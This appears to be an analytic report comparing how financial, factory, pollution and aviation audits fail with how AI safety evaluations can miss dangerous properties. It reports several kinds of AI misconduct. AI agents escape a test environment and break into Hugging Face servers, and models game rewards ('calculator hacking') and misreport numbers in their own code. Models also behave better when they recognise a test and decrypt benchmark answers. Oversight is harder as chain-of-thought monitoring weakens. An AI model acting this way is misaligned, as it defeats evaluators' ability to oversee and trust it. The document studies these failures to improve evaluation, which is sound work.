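Auditors depend on information from the company they are checking. In its audit of the materials company, Deloitte used the company's discount report without testing it. Deloitte also made its own estimate of how much customers would fail to pay, which should have provided an independent check. But according to the PCAOB, Deloitte had no reasonable basis for some of the assumptions in that estimate. PCAOB inspectors found insufficient testing of data or reports in three Deloitte audits in 2023, two in 2024 and one in 2025.

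A test can also be too narrow. At the finance company, Deloitte tested some of the controls over when the company recorded revenue, but those controls relied on the contract dates, which Deloitte had not tested. If a date was wrong, the company would record the revenue at the wrong time even if the controls worked perfectly.

The FRC found that auditors neglect areas they consider routine, which suggests that narrow scope is a more general problem. In its latest inspections of the six largest UK firms, the FRC added a sample of lower-risk audits and found no significant difference in quality between these and the high-risk ones, so auditors evidently make serious mistakes on easier clients as well as difficult ones.

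Relying on the auditee is most dangerous when the auditee wants to hide something. Factories that know an auditor is coming can send underage workers home for the day. Managers of factory auditors told Short and colleagues that experienced auditors learn to detect child labour even when no children are present. Surprise visits should also help, because factories otherwise usually get several weeks' notice. But unannounced audits found only 0.2 more violations on average than announced ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Harvard Business School's later summary of Short and Toffel's research still lists surprise among the features of the most precise audits. The small difference may mean that factories hide the most serious violations all year round, or that many of the violations auditors count, such as missing emergency lights, take too long to fix before a visit.

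Financial auditors may not be looking for concealment. The SEC's *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection* warns them against concentrating on honest errors and overlooking how managers could commit and conceal fraud. This is a regulator's opinion rather than a measurement, but sampling gives a good reason to take it seriously. An honest mistake in a billing system may affect hundreds of invoices, so a random sample has a fair chance of including one, whereas a fraudster can choose where to put the false entries. A company's managers can learn what an auditor checks if the auditor repeats last year's tests, just as Florida's restaurants learned from ordinary visits what their inspectors cared about.

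## How choosing and paying the assessor affects the result

Some of Florida's restaurant inspectors were much stricter than others, but restaurants could not choose their inspectors. If they could, the lenient inspectors would get most of the work, even if every inspector were honest. Companies do choose their auditors, hospitals can choose their accreditors, and AI developers often choose their outside evaluators.

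### When leniency pays

An assessor who depends on the auditee for future work has something to lose by reporting a problem. Let V be the profit the assessor expects from keeping the client, and r the amount by which reporting a problem raises the chance of losing that client. Let d be the chance that an unreported problem later comes to light and people blame the assessor, and L what that would cost in lawsuits, penalties and lost business. Leniency pays when:

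r·V > d·L

Suppose a client is worth $2 million in future profit to an assessor, and reporting a problem makes the client 30 percentage points more likely to leave. Reporting then costs the assessor $600,000 on average. If being caught hiding a problem would cost the assessor $1.5 million and a third of hidden problems come to light, hiding it costs only $500,000 on average. If half of them came to light, hiding it would cost $750,000, and reporting would be more profitable.

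Lawsuits and fines raise L, and the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act acts on the other side of the inequality. It gave a public company's audit committee, rather than its managers, the job of hiring the auditor, which should lower r. It also restricts which other services the auditor can sell to the company, which lowers V. However, the company still pays the auditor.

Concern for reputation can make auditors stricter or more lenient. Investors want a strict auditor, but if the auditee hires the auditor, a reputation for leniency can bring in clients. Leniency may also be unintentional. Some psychologists argue that people deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial even when they try.

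### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence on the effect of changing these incentives. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator. Each plant hires and pays a private auditor, who visits three times a year to measure pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases.

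The system had formal safeguards. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. Yet the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

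The researchers and the regulator randomly assigned plants to a reformed audit system or the existing one for the 2009 and 2010 audits. The final sample had 233 plants in the reformed system and 240 in the existing one. In the reformed system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew these "back-checks" could happen.

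In the second year, the researchers also tied auditors' pay to accuracy. The half whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. Average pay stayed at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants in the ordinary group, without warning those auditors that back-checks were possible. The table shows the results across all pollutants, calculated from the study's estimates.

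| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the legal limit, according to back-checks | 44% | 39% |
| Readings over the limit, according to auditors | 16% | 33% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

These figures imply that auditors under the ordinary system failed to report at least 29 of every 44 readings that were over the limit, a miss rate of about 65%. This is a minimum because the 29-point difference is misses minus false alarms, so any false alarms would mean more misses. In the reformed group, the minimum is 14%. At least a third of the readings that ordinary auditors reported as compliant were over the limit, compared with at least 8% in the reformed group.

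Many auditors seem to have simply written down a number that would pass. For airborne dust, ordinary auditors reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit at 73% of plants, while back-checks put only 19% of plants in that range. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, and back-checks found that 59% did. An honest auditor's reading may differ from a back-check because pollution varies from day to day, and plant operators knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters harder that day, but neither explains this pattern.

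The reform did not stop this completely. Auditors in the reformed group still reported 39% of plants as just below the dust limit, while the back-checks found 14% there. The ordinary plants that the colleges visited were not a random sample, because the researchers favoured plants whose auditors worked in both groups, so the 65% is only a rough guide to audits across Gujarat.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Over the two years, firms that worked under both were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the reformed system than under the other. This is some of the study's most useful evidence, because the same firms, presumably with much the same skills and equipment, reported different results depending on who had hired them and who might check their work.

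### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

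Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for extreme violations, so a plant slightly over the limit had little reason to clean up.

The size of the overall effect depends partly on a few ordinary plants with very high readings. With the top 1% of readings capped, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers argue that the extreme readings were real, since the same plants had long records of violations.

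### Why the parts are hard to separate

The reform changed several things at once, and the researchers had too few plants to test each one separately. They also doubt that the parts would work alone. If a plant can still choose its auditor, an auditor subject to back-checks still has a reason to be known as lenient. Random assignment fails if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring. And without back-checks, a plant could bribe the auditor it was assigned.

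Random assignment removed most of r in the inequality, because the plant could no longer sack its auditor. Back-checks raised d, and the higher fee gave auditors more to lose if the regulator decertified them.

There is some evidence about individual parts of the reform. Reported pollution in the reformed group had been drifting down, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations exactly when pay for accuracy began. This suggests that the pay had an effect, but the researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else could have changed then. Auditors who had recently had a back-check also became more accurate at their ordinary plants, perhaps because they realised someone might check those too. Extra income alone can't explain the results, because a firm working in both groups had the extra money whichever group it was auditing.

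The 80% figure is not a reliable guide to other industries. Gujarat's audits were cheap and almost unsupervised, so there was a lot to improve, whereas financial auditors already face lawsuits and inspections. Hospitals also choose and pay their accreditors, who missed a similar share of serious deficiencies. But nobody has assigned accreditors to hospitals at random, so it is unclear how much payment contributes to those misses.

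### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay, and two agencies often rate the same bond, so their ratings can be compared. In the early 1970s, Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, found that Moody's rated the same bonds higher on average during this period. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

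This is good evidence that who pays affects the rating, but weaker evidence that the ratings became less accurate, because Standard & Poor's might have been too harsh before.

Duflo and colleagues cite two other studies with similar findings. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams within one agency that worked on ratings of CDOs, which are bundles of debt repackaged for investors. The team that monitored existing ratings judged more accurately than the more business-oriented team that assigned them, and the gap between the two predicted later downgrades. Both teams had the same employer, so being paid by a conflicted company does not affect all assessors equally. It may matter more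 whether an assessor's own work brings in the revenue.

### Fees in financial auditing

The evidence that financial incentives bias audit findings in management's favour is more mixed than advocates of reform sometimes claim. For example, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) states that research on auditing shows this bias to be systematic.

Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, found that companies buying more non-audit services from their auditors showed more signs of manipulating their reported profits. But DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, studied companies in financial distress and found that auditors earning higher non-audit fees were no less likely to issue a going-concern warning.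 They suggest that the threat of lawsuits and lost reputation outweighs the fees, or d·L > r·V in the notation above.

Fees in these studies were not assigned at random, and a complicated company may both pay its auditor more and have more accounting problems. More importantly, the studies compare clients who pay higher and lower fees, but all of these clients pay their own auditors. Such a study could find that the size of the fee makes no difference even if being paid by the client biases every audit. Comparing auditors paid by the client with auditors paid by someone else, as the Gujarat study did, would settle the matter.

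The choice of auditor may matter more than the size of the fee. Lennox (2000), in *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?*, concluded that switching auditors helped British companies avoid unfavourable opinions. Companies that switched often received unfavourable opinions from their new auditors too, but such companies tend to be in trouble already, so Lennox estimated what opinion each would have received had it stayed with its old auditor.

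Koivula and Tlaie also cite Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions from consulting for the company. Enron is a fair example of a conflict of interest, but it doesn't show how much such conflicts matter in general. Before the collapse, Andersen's other large clients looked no more dishonest than other auditors' clients, so either Enron was an exception or Andersen's incentives were similar to its competitors'.

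### Boeing's in-house certifiers

An assessor employed by the company it assesses has only one client. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, lets some manufacturers' engineers approve parts of an aircraft's design on its behalf. It does this because it has too few specialists to do everything itself, and the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft better. Boeing employed the engineers who did this work on the 737 MAX.

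Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. The House transportation committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) found several instances in which Boeing's authorised engineers had not passed important safety information to the FAA.

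The committee also obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016, before either crash. Of the authorised engineers who responded, 39% perceived potential "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The survey does not show how often pressure changed a decision, since someone can feel pressure and still refuse to sign. Engineers with complaints may also have been more likely to respond, and there is no comparable survey of certifiers who worked for the FAA. Still, the second figure is worrying because an organisation can only deal with pressure it knows about. If more than a quarter of certifiers fear reporting pressure, a low number of formal complaints would be weak evidence that pressure is rare.

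### Who picks and pays AI evaluators

AI developers have more control over their outside evaluators than companies have over their financial auditors, because most outside testing is voluntary. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes it.

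Money is the most obvious source of influence, and some evaluators avoid it. METR has said it does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. But it still needs developers to give it access. For a non-profit in this position, V is the value of continued access rather than profit, and a developer can withdraw access without cancelling a contract. Limits on access can also cause errors directly, whatever the evaluator's motives.

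If Apollo Research sells monitoring products to the developers it evaluates, it will have the same kind of conflict of interest as an auditor that sells consulting to the companies it audits. Government institutes don't depend on developers for money, and they answer to ministers rather than customers. But they have generally relied on developers to grant access voluntarily, and a government that wants to attract AI companies may want to avoid disputes with them.

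Staff can have personal conflicts of interest even if their organisation has none. Koivula and Tlaie point out that evaluators often recruit from AI companies, and that former employees may still own shares they can't yet sell. Other staff may hope to work for a developer later. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial relationships and requiring cooling-off periods for people who move between evaluators and developers, in either direction.

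OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers outside assessors payment or subsidised use of its models, and that no payment depends on the results. It also says it reviews what they plan to publish for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Making payment independent of the results is sensible, but Gujarat's reform went further by also stopping plants from choosing their next auditor. An evaluator paid in full for a critical report may still worry that OpenAI will not invite it back.

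Control over publication can distort the result more than payment can. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, and three evaluators each have an independent 50% chance of missing it. If the developer can hire all three and publish only a clean report, it has an 87.5% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.5³), even if none of the evaluators is biased. If it must publish all three reports, the chance that all of them are clean is 12.5%.

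There is no evidence that developers routinely block evaluators' reports, and Anthropic did not use its right to veto or redact METR's misalignment review. But outsiders see only published reports, so they can't tell how often a developer has blocked one. Publicly listing every evaluation when it begins would let them see which ones never led to a published report.

### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. An independent non-profit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society. A company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for the largest companies. Assessors would need to meet eligibility criteria and rotate between companies, and they would have a protected way to report interference.

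The proposal copies two parts of the Gujarat reform, the central pool and the outside choice of assessor. It leaves out random back-checks and pay for accuracy, and the Gujarat researchers doubted that the parts would work alone. The fund is also voluntary, so an AI company that dislikes its assessors could stop contributing or refuse them access, whereas plants in Gujarat had to accept the auditor assigned to them. The fund would weaken the link between each assessor and the developer it assesses, but the people running it could still become cautious about upsetting its largest contributors.

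### New audit requirements in the United States

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord in September 2026 and have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company hires its own auditors, the commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance.

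The board committees could provide some protection if they choose the auditors and can stop executives from replacing them, as audit committees do in financial auditing. But the company has publicly committed only to hiring an auditor, which is closer to Gujarat's ordinary system than to the reformed one.

The accord also does not define who qualifies as an independent auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, which Desai (2026) objects to in *Schellman CEO*. A developer could hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was assessing, or agree a scope that left out the most serious risks. Two developers could both keep the commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and would probably benefit from stricter qualification rules, but the criticism is still correct.

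Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). This legal duty prevents developers from skipping the audit when they expect a bad result. Gujarat's audits were also compulsory, and the regulator could close a plant that failed to submit one, but plants responded by buying cheap reports that recorded them as compliant. Whether the Illinois audits do better will depend heavily on who can choose and dismiss the auditor, and on whether anyone repeats some of the tests.

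### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Internal evaluators are in much the same position as Boeing's engineers, because the company whose work they check can fire them. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge whether an employer has misused that power.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI says an investigation found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". It says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but it has not described the alleged breach in detail. The first reports, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), described an allegation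 that the researchers had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak reported being told that the dismissal was over how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a serious incident in July, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers' letter says Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

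The public evidence does not settle who is right. A company can have good reasons to punish leaks, even by people doing valuable safety work, and outside evaluators would get less access if developers could not trust anyone with confidential material. But a broad or unclear confidentiality rule also gives a company an easy way to remove someone who tells an evaluator too much. To tell a legitimate punishment from a pretext, an independent reviewer would need to see what the researchers shared, what the policy allowed, and whether OpenAI had treated similar breaches the same way.

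The dismissals could affect later evaluations even if OpenAI's account is accurate. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the case had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. Staff who don't know exactly what they're allowed to say may tell outside evaluators less than the rules permit, and the evaluators have no way of knowing that a warning was withheld. OpenAI could find out whether this has happened through an anonymous survey like Boeing's, provided that someone other than management ran it and published the results.

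## How an AI safety evaluation can miss a dangerous property

An evaluator with no conflict of interest can still give a dangerous model a clean result. Suppose a developer asks an outside evaluator whether a new model could break into a company's network on its own, and whether it would ever do so without being told to. The evaluator has to choose what to test, get access to the model, draw out its abilities, set it tasks and score the results. She then has to consider whether the model behaved differently because it recognised the test, and what the scores imply about real use. In 2026, a network of government institutes completed guidance on several of these steps, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

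In a financial audit, a later check may catch what an earlier one missed, which is why the audit risk model multiplies the checks' chances of failure. An AI safety evaluation has less room for error, because even perfect scoring can't make up for never setting the relevant task. If each of the seven steps had an independent 90% chance of going right, all seven would go right only 48% of the time (0.9⁷).

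### Choosing what to test

Evaluators mostly find the dangers they choose to look for. In the network example, the evaluator might test whether the model can break in but not whether it is inclined to, or might set tasks that take an hour even though customers will leave the model running for days.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Challenging Prompts, one of OpenAI's usual test sets, reuses conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. It covered only nine of the 20 kinds, all involving forbidden content such as sexual material. It had no score for misaligned actions, such as deceiving a user about which tools the model had used. OpenAI also runs other tests, so this set does not represent everything the company checks.

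A list based on past models also leaves out new kinds of misbehaviour. GPT-5.1 had a new way of gaming its training rewards, which OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". Williams and colleagues later showed that they could have found it before release by having the model reply to a large sample of real conversations and searching the replies for unfamiliar misbehaviour.

Tests can also be too short. OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after several incidents, then turned those incidents into tests. It concluded that tests should last as long as the model's real tasks, because a model can cause harm through many steps that each look acceptable.

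Scope can also cause false alarms. If the evaluator tests only extreme situations, she may find misbehaviour that almost never occurs in practice, and readers may take her result as a measure of how common it is.

### Getting access to the model

An evaluator who can use only the public version of the model may find that it refuses to write any attack code. She then can't tell whether the model is unable to break into the network or is refusing to try. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, each including everything in the level before it.

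| Access level | What the evaluator gets | Errors it should reduce |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Prompts, answers and written reasoning; versions without safety training or filters; basic information about the model; at least 20 working days | Mistaking a refusal for inability; missing obvious weaknesses |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Further training of the model on the evaluator's own data; the probabilities behind each word it writes; details of the developer's test methods | Missing abilities that prompts alone do not bring out; misleading results from small samples |
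| AL3, "white-box" | The model's internal calculations, which the evaluator can read and alter; the developer's full test reports; more than 20 working days | Missing hidden behaviour or deliberate underperformance; relying on the developer's summary of its own tests |

Charnock and colleagues expect better access to reduce false alarms too, because evaluators would have time to repeat a surprising test and enough information to interpret it. They base their case on earlier research and expert opinion, and do not estimate how many errors each level of access would remove. They also warn that one kind of access can't simply replace another. For example, a complete description of the training data will not reveal a hidden trigger that an evaluator could find only by examining the model's internal calculations.

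Evaluators have often had less access than the lowest level. Those who tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had no more than a week, although under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

None of the three levels includes records of how people use the model. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot see these records, because users' conversations are private. Most outsiders therefore can't check a test result against the model's real behaviour, as developers can.

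When an evaluation reports no problems, readers often can't tell how much access the evaluators had, or whether they spent a month on thorough work or a few days on prompting. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports published between 2023 and 2025. Thirteen gave no information about the evaluators' access and resources, and the other seven gave only minimal information.

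Extra access can mislead readers of an evaluation. If an evaluator removes the filters and the model helps with an attack, she has learned what the model can do, but not whether customers could get the same help from the released product, whose filters might block it.

### Drawing out the model's abilities

Elicitation is the effort to get a model to show the most it can do. The evaluator decides how to word the instructions, which tools to provide and how many attempts to allow. If the model can break into a network in one attempt out of ten, an evaluator who lets it try once will see it fail 90% of the time. A real attacker can keep trying, and with ten independent attempts the model would succeed at least once 65% of the time.

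Even the choice of questions affects what an evaluation finds. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell records of tests from records of real use. Earlier researchers had picked five questions that worked well on one model and used them on all the others. Li and colleagues instead searched a list of 20 questions for the combination that worked best on each model.

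Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing would score 50%. The fixed questions understated some models' ability to distinguish tests from real use by up to eight percentage points, but they worked about as well as the tailored questions for GPT-5.4. An evaluator using the fixed questions could not have known in advance which models they suited.

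Most evaluators worry more about other abilities, such as hacking, than about recognising tests, and the effect on a hacking test could be much larger or smaller. But the example shows that giving every model the same prompts can put some at a disadvantage. A low score is also hard to interpret, because the evaluator can never prove that no better prompt exists.

Elicitation can also go too far. An expert who guides the model past every obstacle may be measuring her own skill, and will overstate what the model could do for a novice or on its own.

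### Setting the tasks

Evaluators often use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent found major faults, which can make a task impossible, in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate was 42.2% for safety and alignment benchmarks, the highest of the nine fields.

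A task can be faulty, for example because it tells the model to use a program that isn't installed. If the task is part of a hacking test, the model's failure will count as evidence that it is safe. When Wang and colleagues removed the faulty tasks from two well-known coding benchmarks, average scores rose by nearly 10%.

The inspecting agent makes many mistakes. The maintainers of one of those benchmarks had independently corrected 21 faults, and the agent found 14 of them. Only 58% of the agent's findings matched a fault on the maintainers' list, though some of the others were real faults that the maintainers had missed. If 58% of the safety tasks it flagged were faulty, the share of faulty tasks would be about a quarter instead of 42%, before adding any it overlooked.

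*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) provides firmer evidence, describing 12 defects that the benchmark's authors confirmed in a set of 102 scientific programming tasks. Some left a task unsolvable, and others made the scoring reject correct solutions.

A benchmark with no faults may still have too few tasks to catch a rare behaviour. GPT-5.4 engaged in calculator hacking in about 35 of every 100,000 replies. An evaluator who checked 1,000 typical replies would have had a 70% chance of seeing no cases, and would have needed to check about 8,500 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Auditors face the same problem when they look for a few false invoices among thousands.

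A task can cause a false alarm if its answer has leaked onto the internet, because a model that has seen the answer may appear to have an ability it lacks.

### Scoring the results

A script can check whether a model found the right number, but many safety questions have no single correct answer, so evaluators often use another AI model to judge the response. Wang and colleagues inspected safety benchmarks and found that 51% of the faults concerned scoring, including unreliable AI judges and checks that covered only part of the task.

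Researchers who check benchmarks can make similar mistakes. One way to test a benchmark is to alter its questions slightly and see whether the scores hold up. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) reviews such tests of five safety benchmarks on two models. In some cases, a step meant to alter the questions could leave them unchanged without anyone noticing, which would make the scores look perfectly stable. In others, a script could misread the models' answers. None of the ten combinations of benchmark and model met the study's conditions for a confirmed result, so the checks could not establish whether the benchmarks were good.

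Human reviewers can also wrongly dismiss a correct finding. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a researcher who writes on the forum LessWrong as peralice describes skimming test runs in which an AI judge had accused Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 of cheating. The model's explanations were so convincing that peralice suspected a bug in the judge. A closer look showed that the judge was right, because the model had misreported numbers in its own code.

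Whether a high score is a false alarm can depend on what the test is meant to measure. In AISI's cyber tests, a model has to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated system, and AISI uses an AI monitor to detect models that break the rules. A script that checked only the string would give full marks to a model that cheated. That score would overstate the model's skill at the intended task, but it might not overstate the danger, because a real attacker would not follow the rules either.

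### Models that recognise the test

An AI model, unlike an invoice in an audit, can react to being examined. A model with evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise that a situation is a test, may behave better in the test than it would elsewhere.

Current models are good at recognising tests. Li and colleagues' 12 models scored between 76% and 89% on the measure described above, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI outscored its predecessors. The researchers asked the models directly, so these scores may overstate how often a model would notice a test unprompted. The scores are also reliable only if the models answered honestly.

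*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) studied Petri, a tool that uses one AI model to set up test situations for another. The researchers gave a judge model pairs of records, one from a Petri test and one from a real coding session, and asked it which was real. The judge chose the Petri record only 4.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. When the researchers gave Petri real instructions, tools and code to work with, the judge chose its record 32.8% of the time.

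Realistic materials helped much less when the situation was implausible. In one test, the model learned that it would be shut down and had a chance to prevent it. With real materials alone, the test almost never fooled the judge, and adding a more believable story raised the rate to only 19.3%. The most dangerous situations may therefore be the hardest to test realistically.

However, recognising a test does not always change what a model does. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated when the tests were made more realistic, though even the improved tests were easy to identify as tests. In an experiment by Sheshadri and colleagues (2025), cited in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), compliance differed by more than 1% between conditions in only five of 25 models.

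Other results suggest the effect is large in some models. In a test that tempted models to cheat, peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of AI agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. An evaluator whose test gave the same hint would have understated Fable 5.2's cheating by a factor of about five. The experiment covered a single situation over a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

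*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which Anthropic changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal calculations instead of the prompt. The company suppressed patterns linked to fake or suspicious content, and the model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. This suggests that some of its good behaviour depended on recognising the test, although the suppression could have had other effects too.

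Anthropic examined the internal calculations of a more recent model, Claude Mythos 5.2, for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice. It found them in 43% of its automated behaviour tests, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Without that information, readers cannot use the 43% to correct the test results.

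In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied made safe choices less often in tests than in comparable real use, so the tests exaggerated the danger. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its performance, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong.

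This may help explain the fall in Fable 5.2's cheating. The line that peralice added announced a test and stated that it measured behaviour. If a model's guess about a test's purpose matters most, evaluators can't correct for the model's awareness of being tested by assuming that every result is too favourable.

A model can also use its knowledge of a test to get a better score. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases from Anthropic's testing in which the model identified BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online, and decrypted its answers. A score that included those answers would overstate the model's ability to search the web. The cases also revealed an ability that the benchmark was not designed to measure.

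### How this differs from a manager hiding fraud

Dishonest managers also know that auditors are examining them and adapt. But an auditor can ask a bank or a customer for evidence that the managers do not control, whereas an evaluator who tests behaviour gets almost all her evidence from the model itself. Managers also have to keep a false story consistent across years of documents, while a model has to behave well only during the test.

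An evaluation can wrongly find a model safe even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone. The model's training may have made it more careful in situations that resemble tests, much as drivers slow down near speed cameras. An evaluator therefore can't rule out a false clean result by showing that the model has no hidden aims.

Evaluators do have some advantages, because they can test a model in ways that no auditor can test a finance chief. They can put the model in the same situation thousands of times, change one line and see what happens, and the model need not remember the earlier attempts. With white-box access, they can also examine its internal calculations.

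Evaluators have also relied on the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, which sometimes mentions that the model suspects it is being tested. This written reasoning is becoming a less complete guide to what models do. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) similarly predicts that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. If a model never mentions a test, evaluators therefore have less reason than before to conclude that it did not notice one.

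### From the score to the risk

Finally, the evaluator has to infer from the scores how the model would behave in real use. A model that fails to break into her simulated network might still succeed against a real company with weaker security. It might also break into the simulated network when a real company's security staff might have stopped it.

Williams and colleagues tested this kind of inference by comparing forecasts with what happened after release. They looked at kinds of forbidden content whose real frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Scores on Challenging Prompts correctly predicted the direction of change in seven of 13 cases, about as often as a coin toss would. These prompts are meant to provoke failures, and they can do that well without reliably indicating how common failures are. A developer who saw the score improve would therefore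 have had little reason to expect better behaviour in real use.

The researchers also simulated the release by taking real conversations with an older model and having the new model write the next reply. This method got the direction right in 12 of the same 13 cases, but it could still be badly wrong about the amount. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would engage in calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

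Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation's forecasts were no more accurate on average than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. The forecasts did better where a misbehaviour's frequency had changed substantially, which is where a developer most needs a warning.

### Counterparts in a financial audit

Most of these steps resemble something an auditor does, but elicitation has no counterpart in auditing. The only counterpart to a model's behaviour under test is the behaviour of the people who prepare the accounts.

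| Step in an AI evaluation | Nearest counterpart in a financial audit | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Choosing which accounts and risks to examine | Accounting rules set out what the accounts must show, while AI has no settled equivalent |
| Access | Seeing the company's records and questioning its staff | Outside evaluators often cannot see inside the model or review its real use |
| Elicitation | **None** | A ledger has no best performance to draw out |
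| Tasks | Choosing which transactions to test | Auditors sample real transactions, while evaluators often invent their tasks |
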